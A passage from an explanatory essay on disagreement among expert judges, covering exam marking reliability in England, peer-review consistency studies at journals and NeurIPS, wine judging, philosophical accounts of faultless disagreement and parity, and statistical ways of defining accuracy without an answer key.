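The gap between subjects partly reflects how examiners behave and partly how widely each paper spreads candidates' marks. The study assumes that computers mark multiple-choice questions perfectly, and the seeds may have been easier or harder to mark than typical answers. Rhead and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only closely related subjects or very similar kinds of question.

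Examiners disagree even on questions worth six marks. In the international studies reviewed, they agreed exactly on such questions between 46% and 75% of the time, and between 87% and 98% of marks were within one mark of each other. The English figures were broadly similar and changed little between 2013 and 2017.

Starch and Elliott's later work also gives reason to doubt that mathematics is naturally easier to mark. According to *What We Know About Grading*, their 1913 studies found more disagreement over a mathematics exam than over the English papers, and even more over a history exam. They blamed "the examiner and method of examination" rather than the subject.

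This suggests that much of the modern advantage of mathematics comes from how boards set and mark its questions. A teacher grading a half-finished proof as a whole must decide how much credit it deserves. A mark scheme that awards one mark for each correct step takes most of that decision away from the examiner, although whoever wrote the scheme still had to decide how much each step was worth.

### Errors and differences of judgement

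Dennis Sherwood, a critic of England's grading system, used Ofqual's figures to argue that about a quarter of grades are wrong. His article for the higher education think tank HEPI, *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, treats "definitive" as another word for "right".

Rhead and colleagues don't go that far. They say that some answers may deserve more than one legitimate mark, but the boards record only the definitive one. The chance of getting a legitimate grade must therefore be higher than the chance of getting the definitive grade, though nobody can calculate how much higher from these records. They also accept that a definitive mark may be wrong, particularly when most examiners agree on a different one. (Whether an authority can make a mark correct simply by setting it is a separate question.)

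The distinction matters in England because many students who get less than a grade 4 in GCSE English have to retake it. FE Week, a further education newspaper, published an estimate that about 23,400 of the 120,026 candidates with a grade 3 should have had a 4, assuming that 39% of them had a non-definitive grade and that errors were equally common in both directions. In August 2026, The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English* attributed a larger number of resits to who had marked the papers.

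FE Week's method applies an average for all grades to one particular grade, so its total is rough. It also leaves out candidates who got a 4 when the definitive grade was a 3, whom senior examiners would not have passed. We cannot assume that another senior examiner would have chosen the same grades, because the seeding data compare ordinary examiners' marks with a definitive mark, not senior examiners' marks with each other.

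When a school asks for a review of a mark, Ofqual distinguishes errors from differences of judgement. A reviewer should change a mark only to correct an error. For example, a reviewer who would have given an essay 13 out of 20, but thinks the mark scheme also supports the 12 it received, should not change the mark.

Reviewers still change many marks. Tes, an education magazine, reports that reviews of the summer 2025 exams found marking errors in 198,880 of 513,045 components (exam papers or pieces of coursework), or 38.8%. Schools choose which work to challenge, so this rate does not apply to marking in general. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) shows that 16.2% of reviewed GCSE marks went up or down by only one mark. A one-mark change on a short question may correct a plain mistake, but on an essay it is hard to tell an error from a difference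 of opinion.

Reviewers raised 24.1% of the GCSE grades that schools challenged and lowered fewer than 0.1%, even though about three in ten of the changed marks went down. Schools probably challenge a lot of results just below a grade boundary, where one or two extra marks raise the grade but lowering it would take a much larger change. The most commonly challenged GCSE grade was a 3.

Reviews changed 1.1% of the 6.5 million grades awarded that summer. It is hard to say where the true share of wrong grades lies between this figure and Sherwood's one in four, because the 1.1% omits errors in work that no school challenged, while Sherwood's figure includes differences that a reviewer might consider legitimate.

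A better estimate may not come soon. In an article for the magazine SecEd, Sherwood notes that Ofqual has published subject-level figures only once, in 2018, although a 2017 board paper said it could produce them routinely. In reply to a parliamentary question in 2025, Ofqual stood by its research and said marking was generally good and comparable with marking in other countries.

### Published articles, submitted again

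Journal editors have no equivalent of the definitive mark, but if a journal has already published an article, a new decision on it can be compared with the earlier one. Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, used this comparison to test 12 leading American psychology journals. The journals rejected about 80% of submissions, and their reviewers could see who had written each submission.

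The two psychologists chose one published article from each journal, all by researchers in prestigious departments. They gave the articles invented authors and institutions, changed the text slightly and sent each one back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers involved recognised an article. The remaining nine articles went through a full review, and the journals rejected eight. Sixteen of the 18 reviewers recommended rejection, often for what they described as serious flaws in method.

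With only nine decisions, the underlying rejection rate for such articles could be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. In the blog post *Science fails us again (or, how consistent is the peer review process?)*, Blattman made fun of psychologists for publishing studies "with sample sizes of 18". He also suspected that the typical psychology paper may really have flawed methods, in which case the second set of reviewers could have been right.

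Inconsistency between reviewers would explain much of the result. Peters and Ceci resubmitted only articles that had already been accepted once, and some of those must have been accepted because of a lucky choice of reviewers. At NeurIPS, which has a similar acceptance rate, a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. If the psychology journals had been equally consistent, we would expect them to have accepted four or five of the nine articles again. The chance of their accepting no more than one would have been about 2%.

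The journals did worse than the NeurIPS figures would predict, and the invented authors may be one reason. Peters and Ceci changed the names deliberately, and their magazine account of the study, *Peer Review* (Ceci and Peters, 1982), describes it as a test for a "halo" effect, in which reviewers think better of work by people with good reputations. But the experiment had no comparison group of articles resubmitted under equally prestigious names, so it can't separate the effect of reputation from ordinary disagreement between reviewers. The delay may also have mattered, since a finding can stop seeming new within two years, but that wouldn't explain the complaints about methods.

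A test of consistency would also need some rejected articles, to find out how many a second set of reviewers would accept. Without them, the study shows how often a journal's acceptances were reversed under these conditions, but not how often its decisions as a whole would change.

Armstrong (1982) offered a more cynical explanation in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary on the study. He said that Peters and Ceci were obviously ignorant of the "author's formula" for getting published, which he based on a review of research on journals. The formula advised authors to avoid important problems, surprising results and clear writing, among other things. If he was even partly right, the journals had a problem with validity as well as reliability.

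### Judges who disagree with themselves

Two examiners or reviewers may disagree only because they have different standards. Wine competitions can rule this out, because a judge can taste the same wine several times without knowing it.

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested the consistency of between 65 and 70 expert judges each year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received 30 wines, including three samples poured from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored the repeated samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes scored the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked, much as grant reviewers agree more about weak applications than strong ones.

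The samples came from one bottle, and Hodgson compared each judge's scores with that judge's other scores, so neither differences between bottles nor differences in taste between judges can explain the results. However, a person's palate may change over the course of 30 wines, while an essay is the same on a second reading, so examiners may well be more consistent than the wine judges. To find out, a board would have to give examiners the same answers again after they had forgotten them. Seeding doesn't measure this kind of consistency, because it compares an examiner's mark with somebody else's.

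Experience doesn't seem to make wine judges consistent. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* proposes a test that judges pass by giving similar awards to identical wines, and calculates the chance of passing by luck. Few judges at a major competition passed, and many of those who failed had worked in the wine industry for a long time.

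## Does disagreement show that no correct answer exists?

People often take widespread disagreement among experts as a sign that there is nothing for them to get right. The survey of NeurIPS authors by Rastogi and colleagues provides some of the best evidence for this argument. They asked everyone with more than one submission in 2021 to rank those papers by scientific contribution, and told authors not to discuss their answers with each other. When two co-authors both ranked a pair of joint papers without a tie, they put the papers in opposite orders 32% of the time. The argument then runs as follows:

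1. Co-authors know their joint papers as well as anybody does.
2. If one paper made a greater contribution than the other, people who knew both that well would usually be able to tell which.
3. Co-authors disagree about a third of the time.
4. So there may be no fact about which paper made the greater contribution.

Rastogi and colleagues say only that ranking papers objectively may be "fundamentally hard or impossible". A very hard task can still have a right answer, and the survey can't show whether this one does.

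The weakest step is the assumption that knowing a paper well makes someone a good judge of it. The same authors were poor at predicting whether the conference would accept their papers, a question that did have a definite answer. Their median estimate was a 70% chance, although the organisers had told them that the recent acceptance rate was about 21%. Among predictions above 35%, higher estimates did not go with a higher acceptance rate. Co-authors may also favour whichever paper they worked on most. Only about 36% of the requested rankings came back, so the authors who replied may not be typical.

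Disagreement on 32% of pairs also leaves a good deal of agreement, since two people tossing coins would disagree on 50%. If scores follow a bell curve and two judges' scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that they put a random pair of papers in opposite orders is

$$P(\text{opposite orders}) = \frac{\arccos(\rho)}{\pi}$$

Two judges whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 would disagree about which of two papers is better one time in three, so co-authors agreed about as well as judges with a correlation slightly above 0.5. With the correlation of about 0.25 estimated earlier for individual NeurIPS reviewers, the disagreement rate would be 42%. Co-authors therefore seem to have had a fair amount of common ground, even though two papers by the same people may be quite close in merit.

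Rastogi and colleagues point out that authors' rankings also conflicted with the conference's decisions 34% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 34% covers only pairs in which the conference accepted one paper and rejected the other. Those papers probably differed from each other more than most pairs do.

The survey is stronger evidence against a 2021 proposal by Su to ask authors to rank their own submissions and adjust the review scores to fit those rankings. If co-authors give opposite rankings, the two rankings can't both be the standard, whether or not a correct answer exists.

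### Splitting a score into parts

Cortes and Lawrence had a more precise way of describing what reviewers have in common. To correct for harsh and generous reviewers at the 2014 conference, they divided each score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s score for paper $i$. The shared component, $f_i$, is the part common to all reviewers of the paper. The offset, $b_j$, is how far the reviewer's scores tend to be above or below other reviewers' scores. The judge-specific component, $\epsilon_{ij}$, is what remains, and reflects this reviewer's view of this paper.

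Suppose reviewers would give a paper 6.5 on average. One reviewer usually scores papers half a point lower than others do, and takes off another two points because they like this paper less. This reviewer gives it 6.5 − 0.5 − 2, or 4.

Most reviewers scored several papers and each paper had several reviewers, so Cortes and Lawrence could estimate how much each part of a score varied. From about 6,000 scores, they estimated variances of 1.28 for the shared component, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for the judge-specific component. After removing the offset, about half of the variation in scores was shared by a paper's reviewers and the rest was specific to individual reviewers.

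They call the shared component "objective quality" and the judge-specific component "subjective". The calculation doesn't justify either name. Each component could combine two quite different things:

$$y_{ij} = (q_i + t_i) + b_j + (p_{ij} + e_{ij})$$

In this version, $q_i$ is the paper's quality and $t_i$ is the effect of tastes that most reviewers share, such as a liking for fashionable topics. The last bracket contains the reviewer's legitimate perspective, $p_{ij}$, and error, $e_{ij}$. The scores depend only on the total in each bracket.

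Variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 could come from either of two kinds of conference. In the first, reviewers recognise quality but often misread papers. In the second, reviewers never misread papers but follow the same fashion and otherwise have different, reasonable priorities. Collecting more scores of the same kind would make the estimates more precise, but it wouldn't show which kind of conference produced them.

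### A gap between prediction and result

Cortes and Lawrence compared the model with what happened when two committees reviewed the same papers. They calculated an expected correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, and considered this consistent with the 0.55 they observed. However, 0.50 is the correlation the model predicts between two individual reviewers, while 0.55 is the correlation between the average scores of two committees. Averaging cancels out some of the judge-specific component, so with three reviewers in each committee the model predicts

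$$\rho = \frac{1.28}{1.28 + 1.27/3} \approx 0.75$$

The observed figure has a standard error of 0.065, so the gap is about three standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance. Cortes and Lawrence also ran a simulation that did average three reviewers, and it too overestimated agreement. It predicted that a second committee would confirm about 63% of acceptances, compared with about half in the experiment. They note that this difference is within the margin of error for so few accepted papers, but the gap in the correlation is harder to attribute to chance because the correlation uses all 166 papers.

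An incomplete correction for harsh and generous reviewers wouldn't explain the gap either. Even if the correction had removed none of the variation in reviewers' harshness, the predicted correlation would only fall to 0.72.

A more likely explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, or had similar backgrounds because of how an area chair chose them. The model's shared component includes anything that moves all of a paper's reviewers in the same direction, even a consensus that exists only within one committee. About 0.34 of the 1.28 would have to be such local agreement to bring the prediction down to 0.55.

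That would leave 0.94 of the total variance of 2.55 for agreement that extends beyond one committee. On that estimate, about 37%, rather than half, of the variation in a reviewer's corrected score is common to the wider pool of reviewers.

### Disagreement with an answer, and agreement without one

Judges can disagree a lot about questions that have definite answers. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, had two AI models label 800 such claims by how well the reviewed paper supported them. Another model classed 444 claims as objective, because their truth depends on the paper's text, and 356 as subjective, because they concern matters such as novelty or significance. The two labellers disagreed on 41.4% of the objective claims and 38.2% of the subjective ones.

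The difference is small enough to be chance, but if disagreement were a good sign that no correct answer exists, the subjective claims should have produced much more disagreement. One objective claim was that a paper reported a score of 44.91. That claim has a correct answer, but labellers who look at different passages of a long paper can reach different conclusions. On vague claims, both labellers tended to choose "Partially Supported" or "Not Determined", so they agreed without establishing much.

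Cortes and Lawrence give an example of perfect agreement that doesn't reflect quality. If two committees accepted papers according to how many references they included, their decisions would always match. If the model were fitted to scores like these, the judge-specific component would be zero, and "objective quality" would measure only the number of references.

Cortes and Lawrence say that inconsistent decisions must include incorrect ones, but that follows only if every paper has one correct decision, which is the point in dispute. If there is no correct answer to which of two sound papers matters more, training all the reviewers in the same department might make them agree, but it wouldn't create a correct answer.

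The amount of disagreement therefore can't settle the question. Its causes are more informative, and there are ways to investigate them.

### Does a judge repeat the verdict?

If a reviewer scores the same text differently two weeks later, the change can't be due to differences in expertise or outlook between people. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) had experienced grant reviewers score short summaries of invented applications, and 83 of them scored the same summaries again after two weeks. The second form left out the numbers and kept only descriptions such as "outstanding", to make earlier answers harder to remember.

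Each reviewer scored one strong application and one with a risky research plan, a risky investigator or both. Because Schmaling and Gallo analysed each application separately, the intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation between reviewers persisted from one occasion to the next. It was 0.61 for the strong application's overall score, so about 60% of the variation persisted.

The results for the weaker applications were 0.00 for a risky plan, 0.53 for a risky investigator and 0.62 for both. Each result comes from only 26 to 30 reviewers, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

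Differences between reviewers that persist when they judge the same work again are not necessarily legitimate. A reviewer may be too harsh both times, or make the same mistake twice. But repeating the judgement can identify variation that doesn't come from differences between reviewers, as Hodgson did with wine judges who gave different scores to wine from the same bottle.

### Does disagreement survive shared information?

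If reviewers disagree because one of them missed something, pointing it out should end the disagreement. After NeurIPS announced its 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues contacted the area chairs and senior area chairs of papers on which two committees had reached different decisions. They showed them what the other committee had written and asked for their views. They received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

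Some splits did come from missed information. Respondents described cases where only one committee noticed an incorrect proof, a faulty method or very similar earlier work. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what it considered a fatal flaw. The committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal in two other papers, and the conference accepted both papers on conditions the committees worked out together.

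The 45% who stood by their decisions are harder to interpret. They may well have weighed the same evidence differently from the other committee. But they were also defending their own committees' decisions, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that opinions may be hard to change once formed. For the same reason, committees probably made mistakes more often than the 7% who conceded would suggest. The researchers heard from both committees on only 18 papers, so in most cases nobody knows whether the other committee would also have stood by its decision.

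Letting reviewers talk until they agree is a poor substitute for this test. In the simulated NIH panels, discussion brought the members of a panel closer to agreement with each other but did not bring separate panels closer to agreement. If discussion mainly helped people find the right answer, the separate panels should have converged too.

In *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) tested whether reviewers follow the first person to speak. For 1,544 borderline papers at another machine-learning conference, ICML 2020, they asked either the most favourable or the most critical reviewer to start the discussion. They found no evidence that who spoke first affected the decisions, so something else probably explains why separate groups reach different verdicts.

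### Different weights on the same criteria

Two reviewers can agree that a paper is sound but unoriginal and still make different recommendations, because one of them cares more about originality. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that this explained some of the judge-specific component. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, describe it as a major source of inconsistency. They call it "commensuration bias", a term they take from Lee.

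In *Mitigating Subjectivity in Peer Review via Artificial Intelligence*, Gouk and Shah looked for inconsistent reviews at the 2022 AAAI conference, where reviewers scored papers on eight criteria and gave an overall recommendation. Suppose one reviewer gives a paper 4 for soundness and 3 for originality, and recommends a 6 overall. Another gives a different paper 4 for both and the same scores on the other criteria, but recommends a 5. No sensible set of weights could produce both recommendations, so Gouk and Shah would count the pair as inconsistent. They also counted pairs with equal recommendations where one review had higher criteria scores, and pairs with identical criteria scores but different recommendations.

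They found a large number of inconsistencies, but this count is a rough measure of how differently reviewers weight the criteria. It misses differences in priorities when each of two papers scores higher on some criterion. It can also overstate them, because two papers with slightly different criteria scores may reasonably receive the same overall recommendation.

Their remedy was to learn a single rule from all the reviews for turning criteria scores into a recommendation, using a method that Noothigattu and colleagues had developed. The rule $f$ may never give a paper with higher criteria scores a lower recommendation. Within that limit, the method chooses the rule that minimises

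$$\sum_i \sum_a \left| y_{ia} - f(\mathbf{x}_{ia}) \right|$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{ia}$ is the set of criteria scores that reviewer $i$ gives paper $a$, and $y_{ia}$ is the reviewer's own recommendation. In the simplest case, where everybody reviews every paper and agrees on its criteria scores, the rule gives each paper the median recommendation. If five reviewers recommend 3, 6, 6, 7 and 8, the paper gets a 6. The reviewer who chose 3 couldn't lower the result by choosing 1 instead.

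Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, within the family of methods they considered, only this one satisfies three conditions in that simple case. It follows unanimous recommendations, it never ranks a paper below one with worse recommendations, and reviewers cannot gain by exaggerating. *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022) examined modified versions of these conditions and found that reviewers could then gain by exaggerating.

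At AAAI, the rule's recommendation differed from the reviewer's by at least two points out of ten in 177 reviews, and by as many as seven in one case. The organisers alerted the people overseeing those reviews. Noothigattu and colleagues also applied the method to 9,197 reviews from another AI conference, IJCAI 2017, which had accepted 79% of the papers the method selected. They describe the changes as "arguably for the better", but we can't tell from the overlap whether they were improvements.

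In 2013, AAAI instructed reviewers to give a "strong accept" to any paper that scored 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one criterion and had no 1s. A clearly written paper could therefore qualify even if it was below average in every other respect. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

A learned rule avoids this problem by adopting the weights that reviewers already tend to use. It makes recommendations more consistent, but if most reviewers undervalue originality, the rule will too. Some inconsistency also remains, because the rule doesn't remove differences in the criteria scores it combines. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) argues that reviewers apply even the same criterion by different standards, partly because some know the topic better than others.

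### Noise and error

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* gives a reason to reduce disagreement without first finding the right answer. Hesselberg and colleagues summarise its three kinds of noise, or unwanted variation. Level noise comes from some judges being generally harsher or more generous than others, pattern noise from how a particular judge responds to a particular case, and occasion noise from changes in the same judge over time. In Cortes and Lawrence's model, level noise is the reviewer's offset, and the judge-specific component contains both pattern and occasion noise.

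If $n$ judges give an item scores $y_j$ with an average of $\bar{y}$, and the correct score is $\theta$, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(y_j - \theta)^2 = (\bar{y} - \theta)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(y_j - \bar{y})^2$$

The left side is the average squared error. The first term on the right is the squared error of the average score, and the second is the noise. For scores of 4, 6 and 7, the noise is 1.56 whatever the correct score is. An institution can therefore measure noise without knowing the correct score, and reducing it will reduce the average squared error as long as the average score doesn't move further from the correct one.

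But if no correct score exists, the left side of the equation has no meaning, and the "noise" only measures the spread of the scores. Reducing it then needs another justification, such as fairness. An author whose paper is rejected because of an unlucky choice of reviewers may have a reasonable complaint even if neither set of reviewers was wrong.

Hesselberg and colleagues compare reviewing to taking a temperature. Nobody could trust a thermometer whose readings differed by 3 °C from one moment to the next, however good the reason. This is a strong argument for stable decisions, but it assumes that reviewing has a correct value to measure, as taking a temperature does. They also acknowledge that their measure of disagreement can't distinguish justified differences from unjustified ones.

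### Disagreement without fault

In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), the philosopher Max Kölbel argues that two people can hold opposite beliefs without either being at fault. Taste is the usual example. Kölbel explains this by arguing that a belief can be true relative to one person's perspective and false relative to another's. A reviewer who values bold questions and one who values complete answers could then rank two papers differently and both be right.

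One objection is that this view leaves no disagreement to explain, because reviewers who mean only that a paper is better by their own standards aren't contradicting each other. Kölbel can reply that one reviewer accepts and the other rejects the same claim, that one paper is better than the other. But it is still odd for a reviewer to believe that a paper is better without thinking that anyone who denies it is wrong.

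Even if Kölbel is right that two people can disagree without either being at fault, many disagreements between reviewers do involve a mistake. For example, a reviewer who wants proofs to be correct but misses a gap in one has made a mistake by their own standards.

Ruth Chang, another philosopher, offers a different explanation in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). People usually assume that if two things can be compared, one must be better or they must be equal. But one paper might fully answer a small question and another open a large one, and neither might seem better. If they were equal, adding a useful experiment to the first would make it better than the second. Often it wouldn't, which suggests that they were not equal to begin with.

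Chang argues that a good paper on a large question can still be comparable with a good paper on a small one. A terrible paper on the large question would clearly be worse than the good paper on the small one. Somebody could improve the terrible paper in small steps until it became the good paper on the large question, and it is hard to see how any one step could make comparison impossible. Chang describes such options as "on a par".

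Unlike Kölbel's view, this one allows for a correct verdict, which is that the papers are on a par. A reviewer who insisted that one was clearly better would be wrong, but reviewers can't record the correct verdict on a ten-point scale. A reviewer who had to choose between the papers might also choose differently two weeks later without making a mistake.

But ordinary uncertainty can produce the same pattern. If reviewers can judge merit only approximately, one extra experiment may not be enough for them to see which of two papers is better, even if one is. The papers that the area chairs described as borderline could have been on a par, equal, or different in ways the chairs couldn't detect.

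### Variation as information

Researchers who collect human judgements to train AI systems have to decide what to do when people label the same item differently. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because the latter implies that the different views can't all be right. Researchers who take this approach keep the different labels as information instead of treating all but one as mistakes.

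Plank's possible causes of variation in labels include ambiguous items, uncertain annotators, genuine disagreement and questions with more than one correct answer. Some of these can occur even when a question has a single correct answer, since an annotator may be unsure what it is. Plank also limits the term "human label variation" to "plausible variation", so researchers still have to decide which labels are plausible and which are errors.

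*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) tries to separate the effects of difficult items from those of individual annotators and the relationships between them. In its case study, annotators disagreed in stable and predictable ways, which the paper treats as evidence against a single shared truth. But a common misconception can produce the same pattern. For example, people who believe that heavy objects fall faster will keep giving the same wrong answers to physics questions.

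When people choose different labels, reading their explanations can make it easier to tell whether one person misread a sentence or both readings are reasonable. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) studied people who judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and explained their answers. Those who used the same type of reasoning were very likely to choose the same label.

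## Can accuracy be defined without an answer key?

Measuring a judge's accuracy without an answer key requires another source of correct verdicts. Candidates include the average view of qualified judges, an answer inferred from the pattern of votes, a later outcome, a written rule, an official ruling and the verdict of ideal judges. These give conflicting results even in a very small example.

Suppose Iris, Omar and Tess each score four papers out of 10, and a score of 6 or more counts as a vote to accept. The last column gives the number of times other researchers have cited each paper seven years later. (All these numbers are fictional.)

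| | Iris | Omar | Tess | Average | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.7 | 30 |
| Paper B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5.7 | 12 |
| Paper C | 4 | 5 | 8 | 5.7 | 400 |
| Paper D | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.3 | 5 |

The reviewers agree that A is good and D is poor. They disagree about B, which fully answers a small question, and C, which opens a large question but only partly answers it.

### The average of all qualified judges

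Classical test theory, the traditional statistical theory behind exams and psychological tests, treats each score as a "true score" plus an error. For reviewing, this becomes

$$y_{ij} = T_i + e_{ij}, \qquad T_i = \text{average of } y_{ij} \text{ over all qualified judges } j$$

A paper's true score, $T_i$, is the average score it would get if every qualified judge reviewed it. The shared component that Cortes and Lawrence called "objective quality" is an estimate of much the same quantity.

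Three reviewers can give only a rough estimate of a paper's true score. Papers B and C both average 5.7, with standard errors of about 0.9 and 1.2, so another three reviewers could easily put either one ahead. More reviewers would reduce these errors. A conference that wants to protect authors from an unlucky choice of reviewers has good reason to aim for the true score.

Because the errors average zero by definition, qualified judges as a whole can never be wrong. If most of a field mistakenly believes that a method cannot work, a paper showing that it does will have a low true score. The true score also depends on who counts as qualified. Adding a hundred judges who share Tess's liking for large questions would raise C's true score even if the paper stayed the same.

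This definition also favours judges who give typical scores. Tess's scores are 0.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 0.5 points away from the average of the other two reviewers, or 1.75 points on average. A program that gave every paper 5.5 without reading any of them would be 1.5 points away on average, and so would count as more accurate than Tess. Yet she may have marked B down because she was the only one to find a gap in its proof.

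### A hidden answer inferred from the votes

A simple average ignores that some judges are presumably better than others. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing the true answers. They had patients' medical records in mind.

The model has three sets of unknowns, which Stan's *Data coding models*, part of the manual for a statistical programming language, lists as the true category of each item, how common each category is, and how each judge tends to respond to items in each category. If $\pi_k$ is the share of items in category $k$, and $\theta_{jk}(v)$ is the chance that judge $j$ gives verdict $v$ to an item in that category, then the probability that item $i$ belongs to category $k$ is

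$$P(z_i = k \mid \text{verdicts}) = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{jk}(v_{ij})}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta_{jm}(v_{ij})}$$

Nobody knows the true categories or the judges' error rates at the start. The algorithm gets around this by alternating between two steps, as Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a data-labelling tool, explains. One step estimates the true categories from the error rates, and the other estimates the error rates from the categories. With "good" and "bad" as the two categories, the example runs as follows:

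1. Start with the share of reviewers who voted to accept each paper, and treat it as the probability that the paper is good. This gives 1 for A, 2/3 for B, 1/3 for C and 0 for D, which add up to two good papers.
2. Estimate how reliable each reviewer is. Iris and Omar voted for A and B, which together account for 1.67 of the two good papers, so each has an estimated 83% chance of accepting a good paper. Tess voted for A and C, which gives her 67%. The chances of rejecting a bad paper come out the same.
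3. Use these figures to update the papers. If B is good, the chance of its three votes is 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33, or about 0.23. If B is bad, the chance is 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.67, or about 0.02. Half the papers are good on the current estimate, so the probability that B is good rises to 93%, and the probability that C is good falls to 7%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle. A second round takes B to 99.7%.

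The algorithm ends up rating Iris and Omar as perfect judges and Tess as no better than chance. Its only evidence is that Iris and Omar voted the same way every time. Their agreement would be good evidence of accuracy if they made errors independently, as the model assumes. But if they both trained in a department that values complete answers, the algorithm will count their shared preference as accuracy.

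The votes would fit equally well with Iris and Omar being wrong every time. The algorithm avoids that conclusion here only because it started from the vote shares, which builds in the assumption that majorities are usually right.

It also assumes that every paper has one true category. That is reasonable when the question is whether a patient has had a particular illness. For B and C, that assumption is what is in dispute, so the 99.7% can't count as evidence that a right answer exists. The same votes would produce the same figure even if B and C were equally good.

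### A later outcome

Citations would reverse the verdict on Tess. Because a few papers collect most of the citations, researchers often use a logarithmic scale, such as

$$\text{citation impact} = \log_{10}(1 + \text{number of citations})$$

On this scale, the correlation between scores and citations is 0.82 for Tess, 0.11 for Omar and −0.08 for Iris. Tess, who had looked no better than chance, is now easily the most accurate.

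In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence used this measure to follow up papers submitted to the 2014 NeurIPS conference. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, with a standard error about as large. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that the conference had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

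Part of this contrast would appear even if reviewers were equally good at judging papers of every standard. The conference accepted about a quarter of its submissions, mostly those with the highest scores, so the accepted papers differed much less in score than submissions as a whole. Small differences in score can't explain much of the variation in citations. If the correlation across all submissions is $\rho$, the correlation within a group selected by score is

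$$r = \frac{u\rho}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + u^2\rho^2}}$$

where $u$ is the standard deviation of scores within the group divided by the standard deviation across all submissions. If scores follow a bell curve, $u$ is about 0.49 for the top quarter and 0.73 for the rest. A correlation of 0.30 across all submissions would then become 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones.

The observed correlation for accepted papers is lower than 0.15, but the unexplained part of the gap between the two groups is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. Area chairs could also have weakened the correlation by accepting low-scoring papers that they found promising for other reasons. The result is therefore only weak evidence that reviewers can't tell a good paper from a very good one.

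Two other ratings that reviewers gave accepted papers predicted citations better than their scores did. Their answers to a separate question about whether the paper might have a major impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, and their confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear writing also attracts citations.

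Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) studied 1,008 manuscripts that authors sent to Annals of Internal Medicine, The BMJ and The Lancet in 2003 and 2004 (*In This Issue*, PNAS, 2015). The three journals accepted 62, and other journals later published 757 of the rest (*Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, Physics Today). The accepted articles had more citations on average, but the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited articles, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

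This is less damning than it sounds, because 757 of the 819 published articles had been rejected. If acceptance had nothing to do with later citations, there would be about a one in three chance that all of the top 14 had been rejected. The result does show that editors can miss articles that become very highly cited.

A more basic problem is that the decision can affect the outcome. Publishing an article in The Lancet brings it readers, which may be part of why the journal's choices look good. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found that articles published in the Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation averaged 34.4 citations, compared with 13.7 for papers it rejected that later appeared in other journals. That gap could reflect good judgement, the journal's readership or both.

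Comparing rejected papers with each other avoids some of this. Clancy's review of the research, *What does peer review know?*, describes a study of leading economics journals by Card and DellaVigna, who found that rejected papers with better reviews later received more citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compared rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journals that eventually published them. The rejected ones received only 40.3% as many citations as the median paper there, and the prestige of the journal can't easily explain a difference between papers in the same journal.

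Reviewers can predict citations to some extent, but this makes them accurate only if citations are what they were supposed to predict. In 2014, NeurIPS asked its reviewers to score impact independently of quality, and gave the example of a technically strong paper that was unlikely to lead to much further research. A reviewer who followed that instruction and gave such a paper a high score for quality would seem inaccurate if judged by citations.

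### A written rule

An institution can also write down what it wants. A verdict is then correct if it follows from the rule:

$$v_i^* = R(c_{i1}, c_{i2}, \dots, c_{im})$$

where the $c$ values are the ratings that paper $i$ deserves on $m$ criteria, and $R$ is the institution's rule for combining them.

NeurIPS asked its 2014 reviewers to judge papers on quality, clarity, originality and significance, but gave no weights. Suppose B deserves 8 for quality and 4 for originality, while C deserves 5 and 9. If the two criteria count equally, B gets 6 and C gets 7, so Tess was right to prefer C. If quality counts three times as much as originality, B gets 7 and C gets 6, so Iris and Omar were right to prefer B. Without weights, the criteria don't determine which paper should win.

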